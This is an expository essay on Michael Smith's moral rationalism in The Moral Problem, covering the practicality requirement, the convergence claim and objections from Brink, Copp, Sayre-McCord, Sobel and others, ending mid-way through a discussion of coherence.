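# Brink, Copp and Sayre-McCord against Michael Smith's moral rationalism, and Smith's reply

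## Smith's theory and why it needs rational agents to agree

In 1997 the journal *Ethics* ran a symposium on *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith's 1994 book on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what people are doing when they make moral judgements and whether anything makes those judgements true. Two of his critics, David Brink and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, contributed "Moral Motivation" and "The Meta-Ethical Problem" respectively. The third, David Copp, argued in "Belief, Reason, and Motivation" (1997) that Smith's theory depends on two doubtful claims, an assumption about what people have reason to do and a thesis about how moral judgements motivate. Smith answered his critics in "In Defence of *The Moral Problem*" (1997, reprinted 2004).

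In his reply, Smith listed the complaints his critics shared. They wanted a fuller argument that moral judgements must motivate, a better justification for his picture of the fully rational agent, a defence of his view of what moral beliefs are about, and an explanation of how such beliefs could rationally produce desires. In the introduction to his collection *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith (2004) recalled that the critical papers covered so many details that in places they obscured the book's overall argument, and that he therefore used his reply to restate that argument, which starts from a puzzle.

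### The moral problem

Three claims make up the puzzle, and each is plausible when taken alone. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, repeats them from the book. Lightly paraphrased, they are:

- **Objectivity.** Someone who judges that it is right for her to do something is expressing a belief, and the belief concerns an objective fact: whether that act really is the right one for her.
- **Practicality.** If someone judges that it is right to do something then, other things being equal, she is motivated to do it.
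- **Humean motivation.** A person is motivated to act just in case she has a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and belief and desire are, in David Hume's phrase, "distinct existences".

Suppose a woman judges that it is right for her to give money to a famine appeal. Objectivity implies that her judgement is a belief, and practicality implies that it brings some motivation to give. But on the Humean view, motivation requires a desire, which is a separate state that no belief guarantees, so she could believe anything about the appeal and still not care. So it seems that her moral judgement cannot be both a belief and reliably practical.

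Smith thinks much of metaethics consists of ways of giving up one of the three. A. J. Ayer gave up objectivity and held that moral judgements do not express beliefs. Philippa Foot gave up practicality, and John McDowell gave up the Humean account of motivation. Smith keeps all three and maintains that they only seem to conflict. He qualifies practicality, because a depressed or weak-willed person may judge an act right without being motivated to do it. In the amended form, which he calls the practicality requirement, anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. The apparent conflict remains for rational people, and Smith's solution depends on what moral beliefs are about.

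### Reasons and the fully rational self

The word "reason" is ambiguous. A cat that meows at the door has a reason for meowing, in the sense that she wants food and thinks meowing is a way to get it. Smith calls this a motivating reason: a pair of psychological states, a desire and a means-end belief, that explains what an agent does. A normative reason is a consideration that justifies an action, and in Smith's view a cat is not sophisticated enough to have any. People can have one kind without the other. Someone in a perverse mood, for example, may do something precisely because there is good reason not to, so she has a motivating reason but no normative one. The Humean claim in the puzzle concerns only motivating reasons, so Smith can accept it and still reject Hume's view that reason has no authority over what we want.

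Smith connects morality to normative reasons through moral rationalism, the view that if an act is right for people in certain circumstances, then they have a normative reason to do it, whatever they happen to want. He takes it to be a platitude that what we have normative reason to do is what we would desire ourselves to do if we were fully rational. In *Internal Reasons* (1995, reprinted 2004), he treats this connection as analytic, or true in virtue of what the words mean. He places it in a tradition that includes Bernard Williams, who held that all reasons are "internal", meaning tied to the agent's own desires as suitably corrected.

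Smith also takes three conditions of full rationality from Williams. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) sets them out with some glosses. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. This standard is so high that someone who sensibly leaves a building when the fire alarm rings falls short of it if there is no fire, because she believes something false. Correct deliberation, for Williams, includes finding means to ends, imagining vividly what the options would be like, and settling what would count as getting what one wants, such as what would make for an entertaining evening.

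Smith thought this list too short. He added that the agent must be free of conditions such as depression and apathy and, more importantly, that she must try to justify her desires systematically by asking whether each one fits into a coherent and unified set. His model is what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of particular judgements and general principles until they support each other. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, opposes Smith's conclusion but gives a helpful example. Two people each want their friends to flourish but have no such desire for strangers. When they try to make their desires systematic, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, so they come to want everyone to flourish. If this can happen, reasoning can change an intrinsic desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake.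 Smith regards the search for systematic justification as by far the most important way in which deliberation creates and destroys such desires.

Smith does not stipulate which desires a rational agent must have, a restriction that becomes important later. If he did, he could secure any result he liked, for instance by declaring that nobody counts as rational who does not want suffering reduced. Hubin compares correct deliberation to a procedure whose outcome is correct only because the procedure produced it. The "relevant true beliefs" likewise cannot include beliefs about what is valuable, because the theory defines value by what fully rational agents would want, and the definition would then be circular.

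The ideal self also lives a different life from the actual one, and Smith denies that the actual self should always do what the ideal self would do in her place. His example, which Strandberg (2024) retells in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, is a game of squash. You have suffered a humiliating defeat and badly want to hit your opponent in the face with your racket. A fully rational version of you would be calm, and would walk over and shake hands. But if you walk over, you will hit him, so Smith concludes that you have reason to leave the court. The ideal self is an adviser rather than a model to imitate. She looks at your situation, including all your faults, and forms a desire about what you should do in it.

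In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) defends the adviser again with a milder case. A man who cares only about pleasure and pain would do better in the long run to eat an apple than a chocolate, but resisting the chocolate would take painful self-control. Whether he has most reason to eat the apple depends on how painful that would be, and only an adviser takes this into account.

Strandberg objects by altering the squash case so that you can control yourself but probably won't. A well-informed adviser would presumably still tell you to leave the court, yet it seems desirable that you shake hands and behave, since you are able to. This is a fair objection to the adviser model's verdicts in such cases, because a bad desire seems to lower the standard for the person who has it. It does less damage to the rest of the theory, which would need an account of idealised desires even if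 the ideal self were an example to follow rather than an adviser.

With the adviser in place Smith can state his definitions. A person has a normative reason to do something in given circumstances if and only if her fully rational self would want her actual self to do it in those circumstances. An act is right in given circumstances if and only if we would want ourselves to do it there if we were fully rational, *and* the act is of the appropriate substantive kind. The last clause separates moral reasons from others, such as a reason to order one drink and not another. It limits moral reasons to those with a recognisably moral content, having to do with people's flourishing or with equal concern and respect for them. (Smith in 1994 used "right" to mean "obligatory"; he has since come to think that it is closer to "permissible".)

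In theory, the three claims of the puzzle are now consistent. The woman who judges it right to give to the appeal has a belief about what we would want if we were fully rational, and that belief is true or false. If she has the belief but no desire to give, her psychology is incoherent in a way that a rational person's would not be. The desire, if she has it, is a separate state from the belief, as Hume required.

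### Why everyone must agree

Williams would have objected to the word "we" in the definition of rightness. He thought that two people could be fully rational and still want different things because they began with different desires, so each would have her own reasons. Smith denies that normative reasons can differ in this way. His convergence claim is that all possible fully rational agents would have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.

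One of Smith's arguments is that when two people dispute whether there is a reason to do something, they seem to be talking about the same thing. But if reasons varied with each person's desires, "there is a reason" would mean a reason-for-me when I said it and a reason-for-you when you did, and we might both be right. Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, quotes the moral version. If one person says an act is right and another says it is not, at most one has judged truly, so at least one is open to rational criticism. Since we expect rational agents to judge truly, we expect them to converge on what is right.

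The other argument, which Smith has relied on more heavily over the years, is about arbitrariness. A well-supported belief is not a mere quirk of the believer, because beliefs are assessed by whether they are true. Intrinsic desires are neither true nor false, and coherence cannot take the place of truth, since a set of desires can be general, unified and still quite idiosyncratic. Suppose a person's fully rational desires depended on whatever she happened to want at the start, through temperament or upbringing. Smith cannot see how such an accident could *justify* anything. In his reply to the three critics he wrote that "arbitrariness, as such, always undermines normativity". For desires, he therefore replaces truth with agreement among all rational agents. Such agreement would show that a desire was due to reason and not to the peculiarities of the person who had it.

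Smith also wants to rule out moral relativism, which moral rationalism alone does not do. Gilbert Harman accepted that moral obligations entail reasons, but he tied those reasons to cooperative intentions that people share, or that their desires commit them to sharing. On his view, someone who neither shares these intentions nor is committed to sharing them may have no obligation at all. Immanuel Kant thought that moral obligations bind agents simply because they are rational agents, and that anyone in the same situation has the same obligations. Smith sides with Kant, and he hopes that convergence among rational agents will let him do so without adding anything mysterious to the natural world.

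It follows that agreement among human beings would not be enough. Smith (2024) imagines that every actual person has just one intrinsic desire, that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, even after reflection, but their agreement would depend on who happened to exist. In another possible world everyone might want something else, and the moral facts there would be different, which is relativism again, this time between possible worlds. Hubin makes a related point about evidence, that if people converged after careful thought, the explanation might be their common humanity and not their rationality. Sobel argues that if only actual people counted, we could make ourselves right by killing the dissenters.

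So the claim has to cover every possible being that meets the conditions, whatever it wanted to begin with. Smith says explicitly in the book that the desires an agent ends up with cannot depend on those she started with, because "Reason itself determines the content of our fully rational desires".

### Beer, wine and scalps

Smith accepts that rational people can like different drinks, and he reconciles this with the convergence claim by arguing that a person's preferences can be part of her *circumstances*. He prefers beer to wine. Suppose you prefer wine. If the local wine bar sells very good wine, that is a reason for you to go there but not for him. He can still accept that the quality of the wine would be a reason for him to go if he preferred wine, and you can accept the same about beer. So although your tastes differ, you both have the same desire about what to do given one taste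 or the other.

The desires in question are also desires about oneself, so people can converge in Smith's sense and still come into conflict. Two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves will quarrel over it, but they have converged because each wants the same thing for herself. If both wanted the slice to go to the same one of them, they would not have converged, because only that person would want it for herself.

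If every desire counted as part of a person's circumstances, all rational agents would agree that each person should satisfy whatever desires she has, and Smith's theory would become the Humean view. Smith avoids this by making the relevance of a preference depend on convergence too. Your liking for wine bears on what you should do only if all fully rational agents would want it to. He contrasts the wine drinker with someone who thinks it fine and noble to collect human scalps. We can agree that if we preferred wine we should choose it, but Smith denies that rational agents would agree that if they admired scalp-hunting they should hunt scalps.

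Sobel explains the difference using Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, since he is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it. But he opposes cruelty even for situations where he has come to want to be cruel, which makes his opposition an ideal. Full convergence therefore requires rational agents to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to agree in their ideals. This is a demanding requirement, and it extends well beyond morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they one day stop caring how they look, while others regard clothes as a matter of taste. On Smith's theory, they too would have to agree if they were fully rational.

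### Smith's grounds for optimism

None of this shows that rational agents would in fact agree. Zarpentine, a critic of moral rationalism, quotes the distinction Smith relied on here. The *conceptual* claim is that our concept of a moral requirement is the concept of a requirement of reason. The *substantive* claim is that there are requirements of reason that match this concept. Smith thought he had established the conceptual claim. He said he was optimistic about the substantive claim, but that the need for convergence does not guarantee it.

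The main ground for his optimism in 1994 was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Smith took the best explanation to be that people who argue well are converging on moral truths, truths that are available to reflection although they are far from obvious. He had three supporting points:

- People who dwell on moral disputes overlook how much they already agree on, including the evaluative judgements built into a shared moral vocabulary.
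- Argument helped to remove disagreements that once looked just as stubborn as ours, about slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy.
- Some of the disagreement that remains plainly comes from bad reasoning.

Smith also shared Derek Parfit's hope for agreement in ethics. Parfit had pointed out that ethics free of religious authority is very young, so nobody can yet say whether its practitioners will agree as mathematicians do.

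Smith uses coherence to get from moral opinions to desires. A rational person who changes her mind about what is desirable will come to want different things. So if better and better reasoners came to agree about what is desirable, their intrinsic desires would also converge, and at the limit they would be the same. But all the historical evidence concerns human beings, and most of it concerns people who share much of their culture, whereas the claim is about every possible rational agent. Critics pressed this objection hard, and in 2024 Smith conceded, for a somewhat different reason, that the argument had failed.

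Smith accepts in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that if fully rational agents would not converge, there are no normative reasons as he analyses them, and people who call acts obligatory or wrong are presupposing something false. That is an error theory, the position of J. L. Mackie, who thought that no argument in any possible world could bring an arbitrary rational agent to acquire the required desire if she lacked it. Smith and Mackie agree about what moral judgements mean but disagree about whether there are any moral facts. In the 1994 version of Smith's theory, the consequence extends beyond morality, because convergence is a condition of *all* normative reasons. Sobel points out that if rational agents diverged, no one would have a reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream they like over one that disgusts them.

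## Whether a moral judgement must motivate a rational person

Brink mainly disputes Smith's practicality claim, that a moral judgement must motivate a rational person. If someone can judge an act right, be perfectly rational and still not be motivated to do it, then this claim, one of the three in Smith's puzzle, is false, and there is no conflict left to resolve.

Smith's practicality requirement says that anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. He takes this to be a conceptual truth that follows from what it is to make a moral judgement. The motivation need not lead to action. A woman who judges it right to give to a famine appeal may want to give and still spend the money on a holiday. She may even be so depressed that she has no motivation to give, but Smith then counts her as irrational, as he does people whose motivation fails through weakness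 of will, apathy, addiction or compulsion. He rules out only the case in which she sincerely judges it right to give, has no such condition, and still has no motivation to give.

The exception for irrationality makes the view more believable. Without it, the view would be that moral judgements always suffice to motivate, which Lenman, in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, considers plainly false because people are sometimes morally weak. But the exception could also make the view empty. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, remarks that even an externalist can agree that whoever judges an act right is motivated to do it "unless she isn't". Smith's requirement would be just as empty if "practically irrational" meant only "unmoved by her moral judgements", so he has to show on other grounds that the unmoved person has made a mistake in reasoning.

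### Brink and the amoralist

Brink is an externalist and a moral realist. He thinks that there are moral facts and that moral judgements are beliefs about them, but that whether those beliefs motivate a person depends on her psychology. His best-known argument, from *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), starts from two kinds of moral sceptic. One doubts that there are moral facts, while the other, the amoralist, accepts that there are but asks why he should care. His question seems fair, yet internalism "makes the amoralist conceptually impossible", as *Michael Smith and Moral Motivation* (2008) quotes Brink. Internalists would then be ruling out by definition someone whom moral philosophers have long tried to answer.

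R. M. Hare had suggested that amoralists use moral words only in "inverted commas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates this with an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a lighter sentence, tells the judge he knows that what he did was "wrong". Brink replied that an amoralist may think that certain demands really are moral demands, not just what other people call moral, and still be indifferent to them.

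Externalism also makes moral realism easier to defend. Mackie argued that objective values would be very strange things, since merely knowing about them would have to make people pursue them. A realist who accepts Brink's view can deny that moral facts have this power. As Sergio Tenenbaum explains the position, a belief that an act is right motivates in the ordinary Humean way, by combining with a desire to act morally. Externalists can also explain why many people have this desire. Smith (1989) describes one of their explanations, that moral education gives many people both moral beliefs and a desire to act on them. Brink appealed to sympathy. If most people have a deep-seated concern for others, then most will have some desire to do what morality requires on others' behalf. Moral motivation would then be common and predictable but not universal, which is roughly what we find.

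Smith's exception for irrationality does not cover Brink's amoralist, who is neither depressed nor weak-willed, so Smith questioned whether the amoralist makes moral judgements at all. In *The Moral Problem* he compared the amoralist to a person blind from birth who has a device that lets her apply colour words as accurately as anyone else. Some philosophers say she has mastered colour concepts, and others say that mastery requires being able to have visual experiences of colour. Her accuracy cannot settle the dispute, because both sides accept it. Similarly, an amoralist may classify acts as right and wrong without error, but this does not show that he makes genuine moral judgements if making them requires being disposed to act on them when rational.

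The comparison leaves Smith and Brink at a stalemate, though Smith's later views somewhat favour Brink. In his 2024 retrospective, Smith still maintains that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected in some way. But he no longer thinks that philosophers who analyse moral concepts differently from him must be wrong about the concepts they themselves use, because ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. If some people use moral words as Brink describes, an amoralist can make moral judgements in their sense of the term.

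### The fetishism argument

Smith's main argument against externalism in 1994 concerns good people, and he used it to break the stalemate. Suppose you have always voted for the libertarian party. A friend persuades you that this is wrong and that you should vote for the social democrats, and you find that you now want to. Smith argues as follows:

1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes too.
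2. An externalist cannot explain this by the new judgement alone, because on his view the judgement leaves open what she wants. He has to add a separate desire.
3. Her old desire to support the libertarians will not do, since it gives her no reason to vote for anyone else.
4. The separate desire must therefore be a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.
5. But good people are not like that. They care directly about such things as honesty, justice, and the welfare of their children and friends.

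Philosophers call the desire in step 4 a desire *de dicto*, meaning that the concept of rightness is part of what the person wants. A desire *de re* is for things that are in fact right, or that she believes to be right, such as relieving someone's pain, and she can have it without thinking of them as right. Smith's example of a *de dicto* desire is that of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who wants to save his wife only because he wants to do what is right and believes that saving her is right. Smith calls such motivation "a fetish or moral vice".

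Smith repeated the argument in his 1997 reply, and he thinks his own theory avoids the problem because the convert's new belief gives her a new desire directly, with no general desire to do right in between. Strandberg (2007) notes in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation* that Alexander Miller doubts whether Smith escapes his own charge. The doubt has some ground, because if the convert acts on the thought that her fully rational self would want her to vote this way, she too seems to be thinking of something other than the people her vote would help. Smith has to say that the thought causes her new desire without being part of what she desires.

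Brink and Copp both contested the argument in the symposium, and other externalists soon joined them. Lillehammer attacked the fifth step with three cases:

- A woman is tired of her husband and, for the moment, indifferent to his feelings. At a party she is tempted to have an affair, but she thinks it would be wrong, and her standing desire to do what is right stops her.
- A father learns that his son is a murderer. He judges that he ought to go to the police, although he knows that the son will be executed, and he goes.
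- A man who has always thought morality undemanding comes to believe that it requires him to give up everything he has, perhaps even his life. He has no direct desire to do so, but he wants to do what is right.

None of these people seems to have a fetish. In the father's case, a direct desire to send his son to his death would be much more disturbing than a sense of duty. Lillehammer also notices that Smith's argument begins with people who change their values, while the husband choosing between his wife and a stranger has not changed his. The husband should not need a moral principle to make him love his wife, but it does not follow that someone who has just revised her deepest moral views should be able to do without one.

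Externalists, including Copp, add that a person who wants to do what is right can also care directly about her family. Smith could answer that the problem is the *new* desire, which on the externalist account she has only because she wants to do right. But in a 1999 paper that Wallace (2001) calls a powerful case against internalism, Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argued that a desire to be moral may first lead someone to want to help a person in need, and that the wish to help may later persist without the desire to be moral. Good people may come to have many of their direct concerns this way.

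The fourth step is also weaker than it looks. Strandberg describes someone who refuses to give money to beggars because she thinks they will spend it on drugs. When she learns that they won't, she judges that it is right to give and comes to want to. A desire to help people in need, which she had all along, explains the change. The sympathy Brink appealed to would explain it equally well. Cases in which a person changes her view of what *makes* acts right are harder to explain this way, but Strandberg suggests that such a person often has the relevant desire already. An egoist who comes to accept altruism, for instance, probably had some unselfish impulses before. He admits that this will not cover every case.

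Copp's alternative does cover them. He suggests that good people may be disposed to want, immediately and for its own sake, whatever they come to believe is right. On James Dreier's related account, people have a second-order desire, a desire to *desire* to do what they judge right. In his example, David concludes that it is right to stop using chimpanzees in medical research. His second-order desire produces a desire to stop, which then operates independently and can lead to others, such as a desire to find substitutes. Zhang (2021), in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, objects that Dreier's account turns into internalism. Zhang argues that such a second-order desire would make a person's moral desires more unified, and since Smith counts unity as part of rationality, every rational person would have to have it. But the objection assumes Smith's view of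 rationality, which externalists reject.

Copp also questioned the first step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubted that moral motivation is as regular and reliable as philosophers commonly suppose. Smith can partly answer this, because he claims reliability only for good and strong-willed people, and the many people who ignore their moral judgements may lack one or both qualities. But the restriction weakens his argument. If we call people good and strong-willed only when they tend to act on their moral judgements, it follows that such people tend to do so, and Lillehammer thinks an externalist need not explain it further.

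The fetishism argument therefore does not refute externalism. Smith and Copp can agree that a good person who comes to believe an act is right then wants to do it for its own sake. They disagree about what is wrong with someone who forms the belief but not the desire. An externalist can say that this person is merely bad, while Smith must show that he is irrational.

### From the belief to the desire

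Smith's argument that a moral judgement must motivate a rational person relies on his analysis of reasons. On that analysis, believing that you have a normative reason to do something is believing that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. Suppose two people both believe this about the same act, but only one of them wants to do it. In his 1995 reply to another critic, Ingmar Persson, Smith said that the first person's psychology is obviously more coherent, because the second lacks a desire that he believes he would have if he were fully rational. Since rational people tend towards coherence, a rational person in the second person's position will acquire the desire. Smith treats moral judgements as beliefs about one kind of normative reason, so the practicality requirement would follow. The argument would also give him the account he needed of what is wrong with the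 unmoved person, one that does not simply restate that he is unmoved.

Suppose I want coffee ice cream. If I also acquired a general desire for ice cream, my desires might be more coherent, because the general desire would help to explain the particular one. Sayre-McCord found it implausible that this would make me more rational. Smith's reply, which Zhang develops, is that someone who wants only coffee ice cream can ask why he wants it and not another flavour or another dessert, and a more general desire would give him an answer. This standard seems to me too demanding for ice cream, because "I like the taste" is a good enough answer.

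The practicality requirement needs coherence between a belief and a desire, which is different from coherence among desires. In his 2024 paper, Strandberg reports that Sayre-McCord also raised a question about this, and that Smith's 1997 reply dealt mostly with coherence among desires. Strandberg thinks the question remains open. Smith's list of what makes a person fully rational includes having desires that cohere with one another, but it does not obviously include having desires that match one's beliefs about what one would desire.

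A comparison with belief helps Smith up to a point. If a man is sure that a perfectly informed reasoner would expect rain tomorrow, but does not expect it himself, something has gone wrong in his thinking. This is because the reasoner's expectation is excellent evidence about the weather, and his own expectation ought to follow the evidence. Desires are neither true nor false, so the desires of an ideal self cannot be evidence in this way. Smith would say that they show what is desirable, but this relies on his analysis of reasons, and someone who rejects that analysis will not feel the same pressure to desire what their ideal self would.

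Strandberg raises a further difficulty about mistaken beliefs. Suppose a woman falsely believes that, if her desires were fully coherent, she would want to cut off all contact with her brother. If she acquires this desire, it will match her belief but take her further from the desires she would really have, so she becomes more rational by one standard and less rational by the other. Smith accepts that a person with such a false belief gains a sort of coherence by acquiring the matching desire. This is not odd in itself, since we often say that someone reasoned well from a false belief. But he must then say which standard the practicality requirement uses. If it requires only that people want what they believe they would want, a person can meet it while she is badly informed and her desires conflict. The requirement then also comes close to the empty claim that people who want what they think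 they would ideally want do want it.

Lillehammer objects, for a similar reason, that the requirement makes everyone who is unmoved by a moral judgement irrational, however bad the judgement is. For example, a boy might be brought up to believe that it is right to betray a runaway slave, yet have no desire to do it. Smith can say that the boy has no reason to betray anyone and that his lack of desire is fortunate, but he must still consider the boy irrational in one respect. Lillehammer proposes a weaker principle, on which failing to be moved by a moral judgement is irrational only if one really has a normative reason to do what one judges right. An externalist can accept this principle and explain the reliability of good people by saying that they have such reasons.

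The unmoved person can resolve the incoherence that Smith describes either by acquiring the desire or by ceasing to believe that he would have it if he were fully rational. As Sayre-McCord words it, Smith's principle is that an agent who believes she has a reason to act will, *if she is rational*, desire to do so. That is all the practicality requirement needs, since the requirement rules out only having the belief without the desire. Smith makes the stronger claim that evaluative beliefs can rationally *produce* desires. He therefore has to explain why a rational person should trust the belief and acquire the desire, rather than take the missing desire as a sign that the belief is mistaken.

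Smith's best answer uses the adviser model. *Internal Reasons* argues that what your ideal self would do in her own circumstances might not matter to you, but that her advice is about what to do in your circumstances. If you believe she would advise you to do something and still say "So what?", you show that you cannot accept good advice. Strandberg objects that the two desires differ in content, since the adviser wants *that* you, as you actually are, leave the squash court, while you would want *to* leave it. The difference seems slight, because the same event would satisfy both desires.

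It matters more whether the amoralist has the belief at all. If he thinks that calling an act right means that we would all want it done if we were fully rational, then his indifference is at least puzzling. But suppose he thinks, as many moral realists do, that right acts are those that promote human welfare or fulfil certain duties to others. He can then believe both that giving to the appeal is right and that he would not want to give if he were fully rational. His desires match his belief about what he would want if fully rational, so Smith cannot fault him with the argument from coherence. To show that he is irrational or is not making a moral judgement, Smith must first establish that moral judgements are about what fully rational people would want. Copp rejected the account of reasons that this claim rests on.

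## Whether fully rational agents would want the same things

Smith's theory rests on the supposed platitude that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Copp called this a "familiar assumption" and argued that it is false. If Copp is right, convergence would not help Smith much. Even if every fully rational agent wanted people to give to famine relief, it would still be an open question whether anyone had a reason to give.

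In "The Metaethical Problem", Sayre-McCord also objected to Smith's analyses of reasons and rightness. He had used the example of ice cream to question whether more unified desires are more rational, and that doubt matters here too. If more unified desires are not more rational, a version of me who has them has no special authority over what I should do. Brink doubted that fully rational people would all want the same things. As a realist who does not make moral facts depend on anyone's desires, he could accept that they might want different things.

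All three critics wanted Smith to defend his picture of the fully rational agent more fully, which is hard to do. If full rationality includes only what nearly everyone accepts, such as having true beliefs and choosing effective means, it seems too weak to give people the same desires. If Smith adds more, he has to show that the additions belong to rationality and that he has not chosen them to produce agreement. *Swimming Upstream*, a critique of Smith's account of reasons, considers whether rationality explains reasons, as Smith holds, or reasons explain rationality, and concludes that Smith's explanation fails. If being rational just means responding well to reasons, a fully rational woman wants her friends to flourish because she has reason to want it. Smith cannot then use her desire to explain what the reason is.

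Coherence was central to Smith's defence of rationality in his 1997 reply. In 2004 he described an idealised set of desires as one that conforms to all the principles of reason governing desires, and called such a set maximally coherent. He has since defended parts of this account separately. His 2024 retrospective describes beliefs and desires immune to "reasoned criticism", a standard that includes more than people ordinarily mean by rationality. To work out what is sensible for someone with limited information, such as a person who hears a fire alarm, Smith would multiply the desirability of each outcome by how confident she is, or ought to be, that her act will bring it about. The demand for full information therefore does not imply that people who lack it are foolish.

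Smith also treats Williams's requirement of vivid imagination as a kind of coherence. If imagining an outcome pleases you, you should be disposed to bring it about when you think you can. He defends the demands for generality and unity by appealing to how people revise their moral principles. Even non-cognitivists, who think moral judgements express desires or similar attitudes rather than beliefs, accept that argument puts us under pressure to make our principles more general and consistent. They must therefore accept that some desires are under the same pressure.

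Smith acknowledges that this argument covers only some desires, and it seems not to cover Hubin's example of someone who wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. This person could unify his desires by coming to want all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but it is hard to see what mistake he would be correcting. Hubin adds that coherence is more clearly a virtue in our views about what is valuable than in our desires. Smith cannot make much use of this difference, because he explains value in terms of what fully rational agents desire.

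### Whether reasons must be the same for everyone

Even if Smith's picture of rationality is correct, he still has to show that people have reasons only if all rational agents would want the same things. Sobel rejected both arguments that *The Moral Problem* gives for this claim, one from disagreement and one from arbitrariness. His alternative is the Humean view of normative reasons, on which each person's reasons depend on their own desires, suitably corrected.

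Smith had argued that on the Humean view, people who seem to disagree about reasons may be talking about different things. But if two friends argue about whether Anna has a reason to learn the piano, a Humean would say that both are talking about what Anna would want if she deliberated properly. If learning the piano would serve none of her motivations, even after ideal deliberation, the friend who says she has a reason is wrong. Sobel compares this to a dispute about the effects of red wine on the body. There is a fact to discover, and what counts as good evidence for it is the same for everyone.

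This answers Smith's argument about reasons in general, but it does not help with every dispute. When people argue about whether torture is wrong, they don't seem to be arguing about the psychology of a particular torturer. Sobel concedes that Humeans probably cannot account for reasons that apply to all rational agents as such, and moral reasons may be supposed to apply in that way. But a Humean theory can still allow for many other reasons.

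Lenman doubted that even morality needs universal agreement. He argued that we can justify our moral commitments to people who share enough of our outlook, and that we can take those commitments seriously without expecting every rational agent to accept them. The title of his paper refers to the Daleks, the *Doctor Who* aliens who want to exterminate all other forms of life. Most of us would go on opposing extermination even if no argument could persuade a Dalek. That is a good reply to the suggestion that we would give up our moral commitments if rational agents did not converge on them. Smith can answer that we might keep our commitments but would still have to give up the belief that the Dalek has a reason to stop.

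The argument from arbitrariness was that if my rational desires depend on what I happened to want to begin with, they cannot justify anything. Sobel finds two claims that Smith might be making:

- **People cannot take such desires seriously.** This is false, since many philosophers are sincere Humeans and act on desires that they know other rational people might lack.
- **Such desires do not in fact give anyone reasons.** This is what Humeans deny, so Smith needs an argument for it and cannot assume it.

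Smith's 1997 claim that arbitrariness always undermines normativity seems open to the same response. The claim is plausible in some cases. A judge who found that her sentences depended on whether she had eaten lunch would have grounds to distrust them, because she is trying to get something right that does not depend on her appetite. But someone choosing a dessert has no such aim, and her liking for chocolate is a fully adequate reason to choose it.

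Smith's 1994 theory would leave everyone without reasons if rational agents disagreed about anything. Sobel suggests that Smith could limit the damage by requiring agreement only about the matter in question, so that disagreement about politics would not deprive anyone of a reason to avoid pain. Sobel thinks this is an improvement but still rejects it. If rational agents fail to agree about ice cream, Smith must say either that the flavour a person likes does not benefit her more than the one she dislikes, or that she has no reason to choose what benefits her, and neither is believable.

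### What would count as agreement

Smith needs rational agents to agree on something specific enough to settle moral questions, and not every agreement would do that. They might all accept the Humean theory, for example, and so agree about exactly what reasons each person has, while their desires remained as different as before. Or they might all want to live a good life but have entirely different ideas of what one is. Sobel points out that two people may both want to hear music, or both want to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* played very loud, and that only the second is agreement about anything specific. Unless Smith says how specific the agreement must be, he could answer every apparent disagreement by describing what people want more vaguely, until they all want the same thing.

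Sobel thinks that Smith deals well with tastes, such as a preference for wine, and that this removes one of the Humean view's clearest advantages. Personal ideals are more difficult for Smith. Gibbard calls some of these "existential". Someone with an existential ideal is choosing what sort of person to be and does not think that rationality requires the choice.

A man might have the ideal of dressing fashionably even if he stops caring about clothes. He thinks this ideal is optional, so he does not consider people who dress badly immoral or irrational. If he is fully rational and keeps the ideal, Smith's convergence claim implies that every other fully rational agent has it too. Rationality then dictates the ideal, and he is wrong to think it optional. Since a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, he can't keep both the ideal and the belief that it is optional. Sobel concludes that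 becoming fully rational would have to remove existential ideals like this one, or at least make it false that they are optional.

This is a serious problem for Smith's view, and it extends well beyond fashion. Many people regard a life devoted to music or scholarship as their own commitment, which others may reasonably not share. Some of these commitments may just be tastes, as Smith could reply, but people often want them to survive a loss of interest and would think they had failed if they gave them up. It is hard to believe that these people are all mistaken about rationality.

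### Moral agreement in the past

Smith's optimism about convergence relied on the history of moral argument, which has settled disputes that once seemed hopeless. This history is evidence about ideally rational agents only if good reasoning produced the agreement, and Sobel lists several other things that may have produced it. Much of the argument contained errors of fact or logic. People often argued with those who were in no position to object, or who already shared their education, culture and moral vocabulary. Some of those who won were persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of their case. Slavery, one of Smith's examples, ended in the United States through war as well as argument.

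Smith's appeal to shared vocabulary in support of his view creates a problem for him. Words such as "cruel" and "courageous" both describe and evaluate, so people who use them in the same way already agree about a lot. Sobel accepts that reasoning can lead such people to notice how much they agree, but this does not show that reasoning could create the agreement among people who lacked it.

Smith's use of the evidence is also awkward because, as Sobel observes, religious belief and authority lay behind much of the moral agreement of the past. Smith shares Parfit's hope that ethics will make more progress now that it is becoming independent of religious authority. But if secular ethics is too young for us to predict that it will fail, it is also too young to have a record of success. Smith would need historical examples of radically different cultures reaching agreement because of the facts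 and sound argument, and he does not supply them.

### Where coherence might lead

Without historical evidence, Smith has to rely on the process of correct deliberation. Hubin allows that this process can change even intrinsic desires, which is more than some Humeans suppose. A man who enjoys dangerous sports for their own sake might learn that they frighten his family, and lose his desire for them because he cares more about his family. But this change depends on another desire, and someone with no concern for his family might learn the same fact and keep his desire.

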